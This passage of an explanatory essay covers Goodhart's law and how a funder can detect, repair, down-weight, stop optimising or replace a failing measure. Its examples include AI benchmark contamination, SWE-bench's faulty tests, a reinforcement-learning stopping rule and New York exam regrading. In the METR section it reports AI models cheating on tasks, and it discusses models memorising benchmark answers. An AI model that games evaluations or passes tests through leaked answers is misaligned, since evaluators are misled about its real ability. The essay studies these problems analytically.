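The older model can't have been exposed to the answers, so its 6-point gap probably comes from the harder test. That leaves about 12 points of the new model's gap unexplained, and prior exposure is the most obvious possible cause. This is a rough estimate, because a harder test may lower the scores of weak and strong models by different amounts.

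OpenAI published an audit of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in September 2026.

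Exposure to the answers makes a model look better than it is, and the remedy is to use new problems. Those problems also need careful tests, because a test that rejects correct code makes a model look worse than it is. Existing tests with this fault need to be repaired.

The two can also make each other worse. The audit's figures imply that about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 per cent, have faulty tests. If those tests rejected every correct solution except the published one, a model that solved all 500 problems in its own way would score about 84 per cent, while one that had memorised the published solutions could score 100. In practice a faulty test may accept several correct solutions, so a score of 90 isn't proof of memorising. But faulty tests still favour models that have seen the answers, so scores near the top then reflect exposure more than skill.

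OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so the 59.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to the other 362 problems. Those may have fewer faults of this kind, but they may have others, such as tests that accept bad code.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

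A much smaller difference in how often the model succeeded can produce a 24-fold range. Suppose a model's success rate falls by 5 percentage points each time the task doubles in length. If counting cheating as success raised that rate by 23 points, the task length at which the model succeeds 50 per cent of the time would double 4.6 times, making it about 24 times as long.

Counting cheating as success rewards gaming, but counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have managed the task honestly if it had been made to. Dropping those attempts doesn't solve the problem either, since models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. METR had already warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the upper figure would be of little use even without the cheating. Someone who needs one number should say which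 goal it serves, and someone comparing two models should score both the same way.

### Repairing the measure or relying on it less

Bevan and Hood borrow a description of most indicators as "tin openers rather than dials", meaning that indicators prompt an inquiry but don't settle it. The same is true of these signs of failure, so the funder should investigate before responding, because the right response depends on what went wrong.

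If the investigation finds a form of gaming that the funder can prevent, the funder can keep the measure. New York, for example, kept its exams and changed who marked them. But even a repair like this has drawbacks. Among pupils who scored close to 65, the share who passed at the first attempt fell by about 27 percentage points. An official who didn't know about the new marking could have blamed the teaching.

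The repair also helped some pupils and hurt others. Dee and colleagues estimate that an inflated score had made a pupil 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but 10 points less likely to take the exams for a more advanced diploma. They think some pupils whose scores had been pushed over the cutoff missed the chance to learn the basics properly. After the reform, more pupils resat the exams, and some did well. The funder should expect honest scoring to hurt some children or centres that had come to rely on the old scores, and should plan help for them.

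If the funder can't close the route soon, it can give the measure less weight. In the earlier model with one measure, the best weight was 0.59. Suppose a leaked paper makes the test twice as easy to fake. If the funder keeps the old weight, its average squared error rises from 0.29 to 0.65. If it cuts the weight to 0.42, which is now the best weight, the error rises only to 0.46. Ignoring the test would give an error of 1.00, so the test is still worth using.

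Giving a measure less weight is less useful when its questions are faulty. It limits the harm but leaves the questions wrong, and fixing them is a small burden compared with years of wrong decisions.

### Stopping before the goal falls

The funder can also keep a proxy but stop people pushing it any higher. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) works out when to stop in a simple setting. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The researchers compared this proxy reward with a second reward that stood for the goal.

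Researchers ran simulations of a program in small artificial worlds, such as grids it had to cross, and varied how far the proxy differed from the goal. In 19.3 per cent of the simulations, performance on the goal rose and then fell as the program optimized the proxy harder. That share depends on which worlds and rewards the researchers chose.

In the paper's geometric explanation, each possible way of behaving is a point inside a solid shape with flat sides. The proxy rises fastest in one direction and the goal in another, and the angle between the two directions shows how much they differ. At 0 degrees, the proxy and the goal rank all behaviour identically. If the angle is under 90 degrees, moving straight towards a higher proxy also raises the goal at first. Eventually the program reaches a side of the shape and has to move along it. The proxy still rises, but more slowly, and the goal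 may start to fall.

This gives a stopping rule. Suppose the funder is sure that the angle between proxy and goal is at most θ. Each step the program takes makes its own angle with the proxy, which grows as the proxy rises more slowly. The step is certain to raise the goal only if the two angles add up to less than 90 degrees. So the program should stop when

gain in proxy ÷ change in behaviour < sin θ × the fastest possible rate of gain

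| Largest possible angle θ | Stop when the rate of gain falls below |
|---|---|
| 10° | 17% of the fastest rate |
| 30° | 50% |
| 60° | 87% |

As a loose analogy, suppose a reading centre changes its timetable ten hours at a time. The first change raises its test score by 10 points, the fastest possible rate, and the next three would raise it by 6, 4 and 1. If θ is 30 degrees, the centre should stop after the second change. If θ is 10 degrees, it can also make the third. The larger angle means the proxy is less trustworthy, so the centre should stop sooner, even though the next gain still looks good.

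In the simulations, the rule prevented the fall every time. But it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world, because it stops as soon as any goal within the angle could fall, even though most would still rise. About four fifths of the simulations had no fall to prevent, so the caution had no benefit in those. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential, so it would suit a proxy for a drug's safety better than one for a library's popularity.

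The rule also fails if the funder underestimates the angle θ. The goal can then fall as far as it would have with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ by having experts judge the goal directly in a sample of cases.

Neth's advice to stop when things get worse is a weaker rule, but it doesn't need an angle. People only have to know whether things are getting better or worse, not by how much. After stopping, they look for a better proxy and start again. The rule keeps them from carrying on while things get worse, but it doesn't guarantee the best result, or even an improvement on the starting point, since things may get worse immediately.

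As Neth admits, even that can be hard to know, especially if the effects take years to appear. The goal may also fall for an unrelated reason, and stopping would then be a mistake. The rule from Karwowski and colleagues has a similar weakness, because someone has to know the goal well enough to put a limit on the angle. Both rules therefore need information about the goal that analyzing the proxy alone can't provide.

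The funder can get this from experienced teachers who read with a few children at each of 50 centres every year. With the errors assumed earlier, the average from one year's visits is off by about 0.14 standard deviations, so the difference between two years is off by about 0.20. The teachers would probably notice a fall of 0.4, but could easily miss one of 0.1 for several years. To rule out unrelated causes, the funder could choose 20 centres at random and set their grants without using the scores. If children's reading gets worse at those centres too, the scoring is probably not the cause.

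Even good evidence that a measure has failed may not lead anyone to stop using it. Neth notes that an institution may have legal or other reasons to keep pursuing a failing proxy, and the staff who chose the measure will rarely want to announce its failure. It would help to decide in advance how large a fall will suspend the payments, and to let somebody outside the programme judge whether it has happened.

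### Replacing the measure

If a measure has too many faults to repair, the funder needs a new one, even though replacing it can look like bad faith. When an AI system passes a test of intelligence, such as playing chess, sceptics often say that this isn't what they meant by intelligence, and others accuse them of moving the goalposts. Neth defends the sceptics because a test is only a proxy for intelligence. If a system can pass it without being generally intelligent, people have learned something about the test and should update it.

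This is right, but a sceptic could use the same defence forever. A replacement is easier to trust if its supporters can point to a specific fault in the old test, such as leaked answers, and say in advance what result on the new test would change their minds. The same applies to a funder that replaces a test after disappointing results, and it should also ask whether it would have replaced the test for the same fault after good results.

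The main drawback of replacing a measure is often the loss of a comparable series. After ten years of scores on one test, a single year of scores on a new test can't show whether the trend has continued. The usual solution is to give both tests in the same year and use the difference in scores to convert the old ones. But this can carry distortions from gaming the old test into the new series.

Suppose the average on the old test rose from 60 to 70 over five years, with 4 points from better reading and 6 from gaming. In the fifth year, the funder gives both tests, and the new one averages 55, with no gaming. If the funder subtracts the 15-point difference from all the old scores, the first year becomes 45, and reading seems to have improved by 10 points. But 6 of those 15 points came from gaming, and nobody was gaming the test in the first year. The correct adjustment for that year is therefore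 9 points, which gives a score of 51 and a real improvement of 4.

AI testers can sometimes avoid this by running old models on the new test, if the developers have kept them. The funder can't do that, because the children tested in the first year are now older. It could give a small unrewarded test to a sample of children every year and use the results to connect the old series to the new one. But the funder has to start doing this before the main test fails, when the extra test still looks like a waste of money.
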